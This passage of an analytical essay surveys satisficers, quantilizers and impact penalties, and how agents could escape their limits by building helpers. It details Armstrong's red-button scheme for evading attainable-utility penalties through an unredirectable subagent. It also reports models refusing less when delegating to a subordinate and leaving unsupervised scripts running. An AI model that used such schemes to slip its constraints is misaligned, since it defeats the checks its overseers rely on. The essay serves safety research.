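Armstrong's main complaint in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) is that the definition of a satisficer is "underdefined", because it is compatible with many pathological kinds of behaviour. The threshold does not require the agent to make the least effort needed and disturb little else, though people picture it doing so. If the website agent must keep the site up with a probability of at least 95%, it may restart the server, copy the site to a thousand computers it has broken into, or build a maximizer. Armstrong advises designers who want low impact to define it and program it in.

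A commenter suggested doing this through the order in which a satisficer considers its options. A "well-behaved" satisficer would start with plans that need little effort and do little harm. To dim a room, it would try the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. This order would also settle the choice between repairing the site and building a maximizer, but the outcome depends on how the plans are ranked. If they were ranked only by the agent's own effort, a six-step program could come before a 40-step repair.

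Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, studied a satisficer that breaks ties at random. Their simplest example uses the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and the satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3. There are six ways to assign the utilities:

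| Utility of death | Number of assignments | Chance of death | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

Two assignments favour survival, and the other four favour neither survival nor death. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then among the rearrangements of any utility function, at least n times as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. They treat staying alive as a form of power because it keeps more outcomes available. The theorem covers maximizers, agents that minimize utility, and agents that only tend to choose better options.

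The satisficer's average chance of survival across the six assignments is two-thirds, the same as if it chose one of the three outcomes at random. It tends to survive because two of the three outcomes involve survival, not because it wants to survive. Similarly, if many more outcomes are possible with a powerful helper than without one, and the required symmetry holds, a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes will usually pick one that involves the helper. But a real agent chooses among the plans it thinks of, which depend partly on its training, rather than evenly from all possible outcomes.

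In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that results of this kind do not establish that AI agents will seek power to a catastrophic degree. His main target is an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, but he expects many of his points to apply to its extensions. He separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently is stronger still.

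The distinction also applies to satisficers. Armstrong's inequality concerns what would raise U, but an agent could also care about things that make building an unrestrained maximizer unacceptable. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task, particularly where the harmful option looks like a routine script, but it is some evidence against the view that an agent considers only its threshold.

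### Designs meant to resist the step

By definition, Armstrong's limited satisficer should not effectively help an agent that maximizes u, the satisficer's own utility function, or effectively resist one that minimizes u. It should also avoid large effects for small gains. Building a u-maximizer would presumably count as helping one, so the definition rules it out. But an engineer would still need a way to build an agent that meets these requirements.

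*Creating a satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015) proposes building a satisficer with the help of two other agents, a designer and a verifier. The designer wants to raise one quantity, u, and lower another, v, but doesn't know what either one is. It designs the satisficer, which then receives u as its goal. The verifier cares almost entirely about raising v, and can veto the design before anyone builds the satisficer. The designer has a reason to avoid satisficers that raise v, and the verifier will reject those that lower it. Because the designer doesn't know what v is, it has to design a satisficer that leaves almost any v roughly unchanged.

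Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, described a way around this in the comments. The satisficer could choose a goal at random and let an agent with that goal take over the world, setting the odds so that no quantity changes on average. Suppose v would normally be 0, an agent devoted to raising it would bring it to 100, and one devoted to lowering it would bring it to −100. Tossing a coin to decide which to release keeps the expected value of v at 0, so the design allows an extreme optimizer to take over.

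A doubly bounded satisficer has an upper limit as well as a lower one. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post, a critic suggested an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. This agent would refuse to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which would exceed the upper limit. But it would be satisfied by a plan that builds a maximizer with a probability of 1%, if the maximizer would make 1,000 paperclips and doing nothing would make none, because the expected number would then be 10.

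Aspiration-based agents take this approach further by aiming for a particular expected total, or one within a narrow range, and adjusting the target after each action to account for what has happened. An agent can always reach a feasible target by randomizing between the policies with the highest and lowest expected totals, but both involve extreme behaviour, so these designs mix more moderate actions instead. Many policies usually reach the same target, so the designer can add criteria for choosing among them, such as keeping the result predictable. The 1% gamble on a maximizer would be very unpredictable, with a standard deviation of about 99 paperclips around an average of 10, but a helper that worked relentlessly to keep the number at exactly 10 would meet the criterion very well. Aiming for a target therefore removes the reason to build a helper that overshoots, but other criteria have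 to exclude a helper that pursues the target too hard.

Taylor's own proposal, developed at MIRI, is the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some ordinary way of choosing. It ranks the plans by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. Suppose the website agent draws on 10,000 equally likely plans that a human administrator might follow. With q = 1%, it picks one of the best 100. If only one of the 10,000 plans builds a maximizer, and that plan has the highest expected utility, a maximizing agent would certainly choose it, while the quantilizer would choose it one time in a hundred.

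Quantilizing multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q, so plans that are very rare in the base distribution stay fairly rare. Yudkowsky considers this the key advance over satisficing, because a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, is not indifferent between ordinary plans and becoming a maximizer or building a more powerful optimizer. He also thinks a quantilizer may fall short where good long-term results are very unlikely under ordinary behaviour.

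The protection limits the risk of each choice separately, so the total risk grows with the number of runs. At 1% per run, a quantilizer run daily for a year would have a 97% chance of building the maximizer at least once. If only one plan in a million built a maximizer, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000 per run and about 3.6% over the year. The risk also depends on the base distribution. Administrators often write monitoring scripts, so a quantilizer that started from their behaviour would write them too. If the base distribution instead gives every outcome the same probability, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to the quantilizer as it does to the satisficer.

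### A helper that outlasts its builder's interest

Many of these examples involve agents with open-ended goals, but the argument also applies to an agent that cares only about its current episode. Suppose the website agent earns a point for each fault it repairs that morning and has a threshold of four points. Five faults are waiting, and each takes 15 steps to repair by hand, so in 50 steps it could repair only three. If it can use ten steps to write a program that finds and repairs faults by itself, it might get all five points.

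Strictly applied, Armstrong's inequality gives the agent a reason to build a helper with the same short-term aim as its own. Utility here means points earned that morning, and a perfect maximizer of those points would have nothing to gain after the episode. But a program told to keep the site working until 9:15 and one given no end time do the same thing until 9:15. The agent earns the same reward from both, and the one without an end time is slightly simpler to write. An agent with no long-term goal can therefore build a helper that has one, because the agent has no reason to include an end time.

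Stopping the helper would bring no reward either, so an episode-limited maximizer would leave it running. A satisficer that had already reached four points could stop it without missing its target, but its rule wouldn't require it to. The commenter who worried about minions similarly warned that they may continue unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied, unless somebody takes care to prevent it. An OpenClaw agent likewise left two endless scripts running, although they only monitored a file and optimized nothing.

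The firm could check for leftover programs before it scores the run and deduct points for each one it finds. It would then be worth using a step to stop the helper, even for an agent with no interest in the future. The deduction would cover only helpers the check could detect, and a broader penalty on the agent's effects would have to count the effects of whatever the agent had built.

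## Impact penalties and the helper that is not penalized

An impact penalty penalizes an agent for its effects on the world, so in principle it could cover harm however the agent causes it, including through leftover helpers. Researchers have defined several such penalties mathematically, but Armstrong found that an agent could escape one of the best known by building another agent. His example is the most fully worked formal case of an agent under a limit gaining by building another agent.

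### Penalizing a change in ability

Designers often give an agent a slightly wrong reward. They can correct it later, but by then the agent may have broken expensive equipment. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses this problem with a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so AUP relies on an indirect sign: an action with large effects usually changes how well the agent could pursue many other goals, including ones nobody has given it.

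Let R be the reward for one such goal. Q_R(s,a) is the discounted total of R that the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued only R. With ∅ for doing nothing for one turn, the agent's reward for an action becomes

task reward − λ × |Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,∅)|

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Designers can use several such goals and add up the differences. The full version also rescales the penalty so that the units of R don't matter.

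Suppose the website agent can fix a slow site by restarting the server, which earns 4 points, or by giving itself the master password to all the firm's computers and moving the site to a faster one, which earns 5. Suppose also that R rewards the agent for emailing every customer, which nobody wants it to do. Restarting the server leaves the agent's ability to earn R at 2 points, the same as doing nothing, while taking the password raises it to 9. With λ = 1, taking the password incurs a penalty of 9 − 2 = 7 and is worth 5 − 7 = −2. Restarting the server incurs no penalty and is worth 4, so the agent does that.

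The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent could avoid being switched off without being penalized, because staying on increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. In tests on small grids, as few as five randomly generated rewards were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

### Two baselines

The penalty depends on its baseline, the situation that designers compare with the agent's own. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) sets out the main choices. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the episode began. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did before the last turn but done nothing on that turn.

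The inaction and stepwise baselines give different results for a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Under the inaction baseline, the vase is broken in the comparison world, where the robot did nothing, so the robot keeps receiving a penalty for the intact vase. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes the robot only once, when it moves the vase.

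However, the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down permanently after two turns unless it disables a switch, and R rewards it for staying on. Disabling the switch on the first turn incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing on that turn could still disable it on the next. If the penalty compared disabling the switch with being shut down, it would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount of 0.996 used in their tests. One remedy is an inaction rollout, which follows the outcomes of acting and not acting through several turns in which the agent does nothing.

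### The red button

Armstrong gave his example in *Appendix* (2020), one of a series of posts that he later combined in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). An agent on a grid earns a reward when a robot stands on a blue button at the end of a long corridor. The corridor has glowing squares, any of which permanently gives a robot the power to teleport anywhere. The designers don't want the agent to become that powerful, so they define R as a reward for the agent standing on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting.

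Suppose each button is worth 1 point and γ = 0.9. An agent two moves from a glowing square could be on the red button in three turns, so its ability to earn R is 0.9³ = 0.729. Moving one square closer raises that to 0.81. With λ = 20, the penalty for that move is 20 × 0.081 = 1.62 points, which is more than the blue button is worth. The penalty therefore works as intended, and the agent zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest glowing square.

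Now suppose the parts for a second robot are within reach, assembling them takes five turns, and the blue button is 30 moves away. The agent builds this helper and then does nothing forever. The helper walks to a glowing square in two moves and teleports to the blue button on the third. The reward arrives after eight turns instead of 30, so it is worth 0.43 points instead of 0.04.

The agent incurs no penalty while it builds the helper, because it stays two moves from a glowing square and walking there remains its quickest way to the red button. Once it has finished building, it does nothing. The stepwise baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. In a world without chance events the two are identical, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. The penalty doesn't limit the helper's power, because it measures only the agent's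 own ability.

In Armstrong's combined post, which uses a different grid, the agent first assembles the helper without legs, then programs it to do nothing for two turns before carrying out the agent's plan, and attaches the legs last. The idle turns ensure that switching the helper on neither speeds up nor blocks the agent's own route to the red button.

### Settling the policy before building

Armstrong's *In theory* (2020) gives a general recipe. The agent programs its helper to dismantle itself if the agent starts to pursue R, and otherwise to get on with the task. The penalty depends on how much R the agent could earn if it pursued R from now on. In that case the helper would be gone, so the amount is the same as if the agent had never built it. The agent never actually pursues R, so the helper keeps working.

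For example, the website agent might write a program that holds the master password but deletes itself if the agent tries to email the customers. The agent's measured ability to email them stays at 2 points, even though the program can now access every computer in the firm.

The agent must settle the helper's policy before building it. If a half-finished helper could still be given any program, the agent could use it to pursue R, so the agent's measured ability might rise during construction. The agent also can't keep full control of the finished helper, because being able to order it to the red button would count as the agent's own ability. The penalty therefore favours helpers that their builder can't redirect, which people would also find hardest to stop through the agent.

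### Charging for the helper when it is built

Krakovna replied in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), another post in the series. She argued that without rollouts, the stepwise baseline misses all delayed effects, whether or not a helper causes them. A rollout compares what happens if the agent builds the helper and then does nothing for k turns with what happens if it does nothing for k + 1 turns. Anything the helper does in those k turns can add to the penalty for building it.

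It added nothing in the corridor because R rewarded only the agent for pressing the red button, and the helper went only to the blue one. Krakovna suggested that designers could choose rewards that a helper would always trigger, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed.

Armstrong objected that this would require a definition of a subagent. Krakovna answered that designers need only recognize the starting state. Armstrong also objected that a penalty for building the helper isn't enough, because it must exceed the penalty for not building it. Doing nothing forever incurs no penalty, but designers want a useful agent, so they will set λ low enough to permit some useful action. A capable helper could control its effect on the measured rewards more finely than most ordinary actions allow, so building one might be the way to do the job with the lowest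 penalty.

Krakovna agreed that this was the right comparison and described a case where it could favour building a helper. Suppose an agent is driving along a winding road. At each bend, a rollout compares turning the wheel with doing nothing, which would cause a crash, so the agent is penalized for staying on the road. If it builds a helper to drive and then does nothing, it avoids those repeated penalties. She regarded this as a general fault in rollouts that designers need to fix.

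Armstrong also argued that rollouts only partly restore the original limit. Once the helper exists, rollouts act like an inaction baseline that starts from the helper's creation. With rollouts, the helper in the corridor could not press the red button, but it could still gain the power to teleport, which the designers wanted to prevent. In *(In)action rollouts*, he tried to remove the remaining restriction by having the agent signal to the helper that it was not in the imagined rollout. A commenter doubted that the helper could meet all the conditions unless it did nothing, and the exchange ended without agreement.

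Krakovna's reply shows that a well-designed penalty can apply to building a helper. Whether the penalty would be large enough to deter the agent depends on the agent's alternatives, and neither of them calculated that for a realistic task.

### Penalizing gains towards the agent's own goal

Turner proposed replacing R with the agent's own task reward, so that the agent is penalized for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. In the corridor, it would be penalized for becoming better able to get a robot onto the blue button. A helper can dismantle itself whenever the agent pursues the red button and still be useful, because the agent never will. The same trick wouldn't work for the blue button, because the agent would lose the helper whenever it pursued its own goal.

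This deals with a badly chosen R but not with the baseline. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could still bring the penalty to zero by doing nothing once the helper existed, so it only had to avoid the penalty while building the helper. Suppose building takes ten turns. The agent programs the helper to wait one turn if it is finished on time and to start at once if it is finished a turn late. The helper then starts on the same turn whether the agent works or pauses on a given turn. Both choices leave the agent equally able to reach its goal, so building incurs no penalty. Turner expected the flaw to be fixable, but he took its survival through several revisions as evidence that it was harder to fix than earlier flaws.

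### Limits on an agent and limits on results

The loophole doesn't affect every kind of penalty. Armstrong's results for the inaction baseline are roughly as follows:

| What the penalty discourages | Does a helper get round it? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent gaining an ability | Largely, because the helper can have the ability if it doesn't use it in the way the penalty measures |
| The agent losing an ability | No |
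| Changes in the world, whatever causes them | No |

In one of his grids, for example, the agent would have to give the helper its only pair of legs. The agent would then incur a penalty for no longer being able to reach the red button, unless it could order the helper to go there.

A penalty on changes in the world avoids the problem because its definition doesn't refer to the agent. It still needs the inaction baseline, since under the stepwise baseline an idle agent gets no penalty for any change. But the inaction baseline can reward a robot for putting the vase back on the belt.

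Armstrong observes that an agent can sometimes escape a penalty on its future options without a helper, by restricting those options. If it can lock itself into walking in a straight line, it can pass right beside the red button without becoming able to step onto it.

A cap of 50 steps per episode also applies to a single agent. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong considers an AI that must achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles. The AI could use some of those cycles to create a subagent without that restriction. A satisficer can escape its limit in the same way, by building a maximizer.

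### Defining a subagent

A rule against subagents would have to define them. Armstrong asks whether a corporation counts, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. His best suggestion in 2015 was that a subagent plans and reacts to events, but an agent could then build a helper that didn't react in the way the definition specified. The helper could even be a boulder that the agent sets rolling towards the blue button.

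In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) tried to define a subagent by how it processes information. In his example, a paperclip is behind one of 100 doors, and an AI programs a robot to fetch it, then goes to sleep. An announcement then gives the paperclip's location. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens succeeds every time, and the difference measures how much the robot acts as an agent. Armstrong expected the definition to fail unless something was added to it. One commenter suspected that banning subagents would be much harder than designing limits that give an agent no reason to build them, and Armstrong agreed.

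*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) avoids having to define a helper by treating it as one more physical process that an agent can start. In its example, a factory agent can build a second assembly line that obeys a stop signal or, for the same price, one that ignores it. An agent that considers what happens after someone presses its own stop button has a reason to avoid the line that can't be stopped, which an agent indifferent to that period would lack.

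Designers can also make starting a helper a separate, named action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this and requires every helper to inherit its parent's goals, which include a version of AUP; the protection depends on this inheritance. Nayebi uses the halting problem to prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the safety rules. Checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, however, so a short horizon makes an agent easier to verify, provided the check includes its helpers.

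### From ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong's examples show that a definition of impact can fail, but not that any agent has exploited the failure. His agents know exactly how their world works and can calculate how each action changes their abilities. The general recipe assumes that the agent can build the helper in a single action and that the helper can see the agent's policy. Armstrong thinks his argument is most open to criticism when the agent needs many steps to build the helper. He argues that a superintelligent agent could usually manage it, since nobody has shown that it is impossible. Current language-model agents don't normally calculate values like Q_R, so they would be unlikely to carry out this scheme. An agent can get round a step cap without such calculations, because the cap on the parent doesn't count the helper's steps.

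A similar penalty can work with language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace Q_R with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. After a harmful outcome, the system increases the penalty's weight, which pushes the agent towards the default. In their tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger coding agent that was deliberately misaligned. The penalty could deter an agent from starting a dangerous helper. But once the helper is running, an agent that chooses the default incurs no penalty, and increasing the weight can't make it more cautious. The method's guarantee assumes that enough caution eventually prevents harm, which would be false if the helper kept causing it.

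Some evidence also suggests that delegation weakens limits on what a language model will do itself. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) gave six models harmful tasks, first alone and then with a subordinate model they could pass the work to. Four of them refused much less often when they had a subordinate. This didn't always lead to more harm, because three of the models often removed the harmful part before passing a task on. With Claude, the full harmful task was carried out in 20% of cases when it worked alone and 4% when it had a subordinate. It was the only model for which that rate fell.

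## The case that builders and operators lengthen the horizon

Most agents that work for days do so because people wanted them to, whereas in Armstrong's examples the agent itself thinks of a helper, builds it and switches it on. A chain of short runs needs state carried from one run to the next, a trigger, and resources that don't count against each run's limit. In the website example, the firm supplies all three. It set the morning schedule, keeps the notes file on its server and pays the bill. If it cancelled the schedule, no further run would start. On this view, extending the horizon is mainly a product decision rather than a scheme by the agent.

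Some of the best evidence comes from engineers whose agents stopped too soon. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes "agentic laziness", in which a model with a long, multi-part task finds an excuse to stop partway, for example that it is getting late. An engineer at Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled. In these cases, people supplied the push to continue by writing software to keep the agent working, though stopping early doesn't prove that a model has no long-term aims.

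### Restarting the agent

The simplest such software is a one-line shell script, which the programmer Geoffrey Huntley describes in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*. The script gives a coding agent a file of instructions, waits for the agent to stop, and then gives it the same file again, in an endless loop. Huntley used it to build a new programming language.

Each run starts with a fresh context window. Huntley insists that each run should do only one thing, because results get worse as the window fills. On every run, the agent reads the instruction file, which states the project's ultimate goal. A separate plan file lists the remaining work in order of priority. The agent picks the item it considers most important, does it and updates the plan. It also writes a note beside each test explaining why the test matters, because later runs won't have that reasoning in their context.

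A cap on each run barely affects this arrangement, which keeps runs short by design. Huntley writes that the technique works with any tool that doesn't cap tool calls and usage, but only a cap on total usage would end the loop. A cap on the calls in one run would just make the script start the next run sooner.

The loop doesn't replace human judgement about what to build. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* describes an early attempt in which the writer read neither the specifications nor the code. The output was poor, and the specifications turned out to be badly wrong.

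Anthropic offers a version of the loop as an add-on for Claude Code. According to its *Ralph Loop* page, the add-on stops a session from ending and feeds the prompt in again until the agent outputs an agreed phrase or reaches a limit on rounds that the user can set. The page showed 196,527 installs on 3 December 2026, though many of the people who installed it may never have run a long loop.

Users can also write such a rule themselves. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives an example script that runs a project's tests whenever the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if any fail. To prevent an endless loop, the script includes a guard that lets the agent stop if the script has already sent it back once, and whoever writes that guard decides how long the agent can continue.

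### Notes, summaries and schedules

A restarted agent has to know where the last run ended. AI Engineer (2026), in an account of a talk by Anthropic staff, describes a scaffold that the company published in November 2025. One agent takes a broad request, such as building a web browser, and creates a list of features, a progress file, a setup script and a repository that stores each version of the code. Every feature has a flag showing whether it passes its tests. A coding agent then works on one feature at a time. The flags preserve the goal between runs, because the next run has something to do as long as any feature is failing, and no run has to plan the whole browser.

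Mishra-Sharma used similar notes when Claude spent several days writing software that models the early universe. The progress file recorded failed approaches as well as finished work, because later sessions would otherwise repeat the failures. A second file held the standing instructions, including the required accuracy, and Claude could edit them as it worked.

People supply only part of the state carried between runs. They provide the files and the rule that each run must read them, but the agent writes much of the content. In Huntley's loop, that includes the list of what to do next. Huntley watches the list closely and has thrown it away several times. An operator who never read it would leave the choice of subgoals to the agent.

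With compaction, the same run continues from a summary, and the agent keeps its aim if the summary or the standing instructions contain it. Anthropic's engineer contrasts this with a context reset, which clears the window and starts a fresh agent from a handover note. Compaction alone didn't stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, so the scaffold used resets, which took extra time and tokens and lost anything the note left out.

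Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session. Opus 4.5 still needed the work divided into small pieces, but with Opus 4.6 the agent that wrote the code worked for over two hours without this. Some of the persistence that builders used to write into the scaffold now comes from the model. Defenders of the view can reply that training a model to work for longer is also a product decision by the company.

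Hosted services make long tasks less likely to end by accident. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores each session's log outside both the context window and the software that runs the agent loop. If that software crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event.

A scheduled agent starts at set times and takes its goal from a saved prompt. OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat works this way. Most scheduled work is probably dull. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from its customers' software. Routine health checks during heartbeats were among the most autonomous groups, at 8.0 out of 10, but scored only 1.1 for risk. A person can also set an end time in advance. Mishra-Sharma's sample script books 48 hours on a shared computer, and the agent's session can't run past the booking.

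None of this takes much skill. *Long-running Agents*, an engineer's guide, estimates that a reader could build a working version in an evening with a short script and a data file. So a vendor that removed these features from its product would not stop a determined operator from adding them.

### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public data on what users choose. For Claude Code, it measures turns in Bolin's sense, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

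| Measure | Earlier period or newer users | Later period or experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
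| Human interventions per session at Anthropic | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Run length grew almost entirely among the longest turns. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Elsewhere in the same study, Anthropic puts the 99.9th percentile at about 42 minutes, which fits that decline.

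Anthropic argues that if the models' abilities alone determined run length, it would have jumped with each new model. Because it rose smoothly across releases, the company thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. This is only modest evidence that people lengthen the horizon. Users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would turn a jump into a gradual rise. The user base also doubled between January and mid-February. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, read the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out, so releases may matter more than the autumn figures suggest.

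The approval figures are more direct evidence of choice. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, so a user has to turn automatic approval on. Experienced users do this about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic attributes this to their watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action in advance. Harder tasks could also account for some of the extra interruptions.

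People also seem to watch less closely when the work is complex. In software that customers built on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

These numbers measure how long people leave an agent alone, not how long a pursuit lasts. A loop that restarted an agent for a hundred runs of ten minutes would take almost 17 hours, but no single run would last close to 45 minutes. Subagents can shorten turns while increasing the work done in them. The Claude Code figures also cover only interactive sessions, so they probably miss many of the loops and scheduled jobs that extend the horizon most.

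### Why firms want longer runs

Mishra-Sharma compares an idle agent to an idle computer. Researchers have long run experiments overnight, and now a night without agents at work feels like lost progress too. Waiting for approval also delays work. If the website agent needed permission for each of 40 steps, and an employee took three minutes to notice and answer each request, approvals would add two hours to a ten-minute repair.

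The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI gives people information or advice and leaves them to act on it. Gwern expected agents to displace such tools partly because people are slow and expensive, so a firm that takes them out of the loop gains on its rivals. Gwern also argued that agents would be more capable, since a system that can choose which data to collect, what to try next and how much computing to use can learn more than one that only answers questions. A coding agent that runs tests and reads the errors, for example, can correct mistakes that a model which only prints code would leave in place. The "want" in the title refers to these pressures, not to a desire in the software.

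Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument, which he presented as a weaker companion to his argument about satisficers. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, so for many goals the best plan may be to turn it into an agent that pursues them. If the website's owner asked a chatbot how to keep the site up all year, it might sensibly recommend running an agent every morning. The owner would still make the decision, but the model would have suggested the longer horizon.

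Higher costs discourage longer runs. In one comparison by Anthropic's engineer, a scaffold with several agents produced a much better video-game editor than a single agent, but cost over 20 times as much. A later project, a music program, took about four hours and \$124. Huntley accepts that his loop is wasteful because every run rereads the specifications. Firms will extend the horizon when they expect the extra work to be worth the money, and many apparently do. In a later study, Anthropic reports that the share of projects with active coding agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has more than doubled since late 2025.

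### When the model decides to delegate

Once a scaffold gives a model a tool for starting subagents, the model can decide when to use it, even though people may have built the loop. Models in OpenAI's products have gained more of this discretion over time. In June 2026, OpenAI still said that Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked.

*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, an independent guide, reports that a release on 22 June introduced three delegation modes. One disabled delegation, one allowed it only on explicit request, and a "proactive" mode let the system start subagents whenever it judged that they would help. The guide adds that nobody had documented in detail how the system decided this.

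By September, OpenAI had documented a setting called Ultra in ChatGPT Work, a related product. With Ultra on, ChatGPT could delegate without being asked if parallel agents would make the work significantly faster or better. At most other settings, the user still had to ask. Codex on a user's own computer delegated when the user asked or when a project's instruction file called for it. In a shared project, a colleague might have written that file months earlier, so the current user's consent would be rather indirect. According to the guide, however, instruction files could not trigger delegation in the request-only mode, so either the behaviour changed over the summer or the guide was wrong.

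Claude Code often starts subagents without being asked. Users can define their own types of subagent, and Claude decides when to use each one by comparing the task with the user's description of that type. Anthropic warns that defining too many types makes this automatic delegation less reliable.

Defenders of the builder view can answer that people asked for this discretion. According to the guide, some Codex users complained that they had to repeat their permission turn after turn, while administrators wanted a way to forbid delegation. The new modes served both groups. The model's discretion can also shorten a run. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

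That answer explains where the discretion comes from, but it weakens the original claim. Someone who turns on proactive delegation knows that subagents may start, but leaves the model to decide when, how many and for what purpose. Anthropic describes the autonomy of agents as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", which is more accurate than saying that people alone set the horizon. The claim would be weaker still if agents often extended their own reach without permission.

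### Who answers for a runaway task

If the horizon is a product decision, the people who made it should answer for the result. Suppose an employee puts the website agent in a restart loop on Friday evening with no limit on rounds. By Monday the agent has spent thousands of dollars and rewritten pages that nobody wanted changed. On this view the firm is responsible because it chose the loop and left out the limit, even if no single run did anything unusual.

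Huntley takes this attitude to his own project. When the loop goes wrong, he blames the operator and adjusts the instructions. He once took a month to notice that his specification defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways. But accepting blame is easier when you have lost only your own time, and a customer harmed by the website agent might reasonably blame others besides the firm.

The vendor would share responsibility if it had made endless restarts the default or turned on proactive delegation without telling its users. Proactive delegation is the hardest case, because the vendor trained the model and the operator chose the setting, but neither chose the subagent that did the damage. Blaming the agent would leave nobody to pay for the harm, so the vendor, the operator or both must pay.

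Responsibility also depends on who can see the whole task. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's own software into one session. A firm that wrote its own scaffold may be the only party able to see that 300 harmless-looking runs belong to one task. Anthropic can link requests across sessions in Claude Code, and its hosted service keeps the log. In those products Anthropic could notice a task that had been running for weeks, which gives it more of a duty to act, although users' privacy limits how closely it should look.

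Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor the work and intervene. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its data show that experienced users move away from step-by-step approval. Its standard would have to require more than access to a stop button, because the employee who started the loop on Friday had access to one all weekend.

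## The case that one budget for the whole tree restores the limit

A fixed budget would have stopped the Friday loop without anyone having to watch it, if every restart had drawn on the same budget. On this view, per-episode limits fail because they apply to each agent separately. A whole-tree budget is shared by the first agent and every agent below it, so starting a helper doesn't increase the total. If the earlier tree of 3,906 agents had to share 100,000 tokens, each agent would get about 26, too few to read an instruction.

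### The conservation rule

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, attach a contract to each agent. It specifies the agent's inputs, required outputs and tools, the resources and time it may use, and the conditions for success and for stopping. The resources can include tokens, web searches, computing time and money, each with its own limit. For each resource, the amounts that all the agents consume may not add up to more than the system's budget B:

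c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

An agent can issue contracts to helpers, and the helpers can issue their own. The allowances an agent gives its helpers must not total more than its own allowance.

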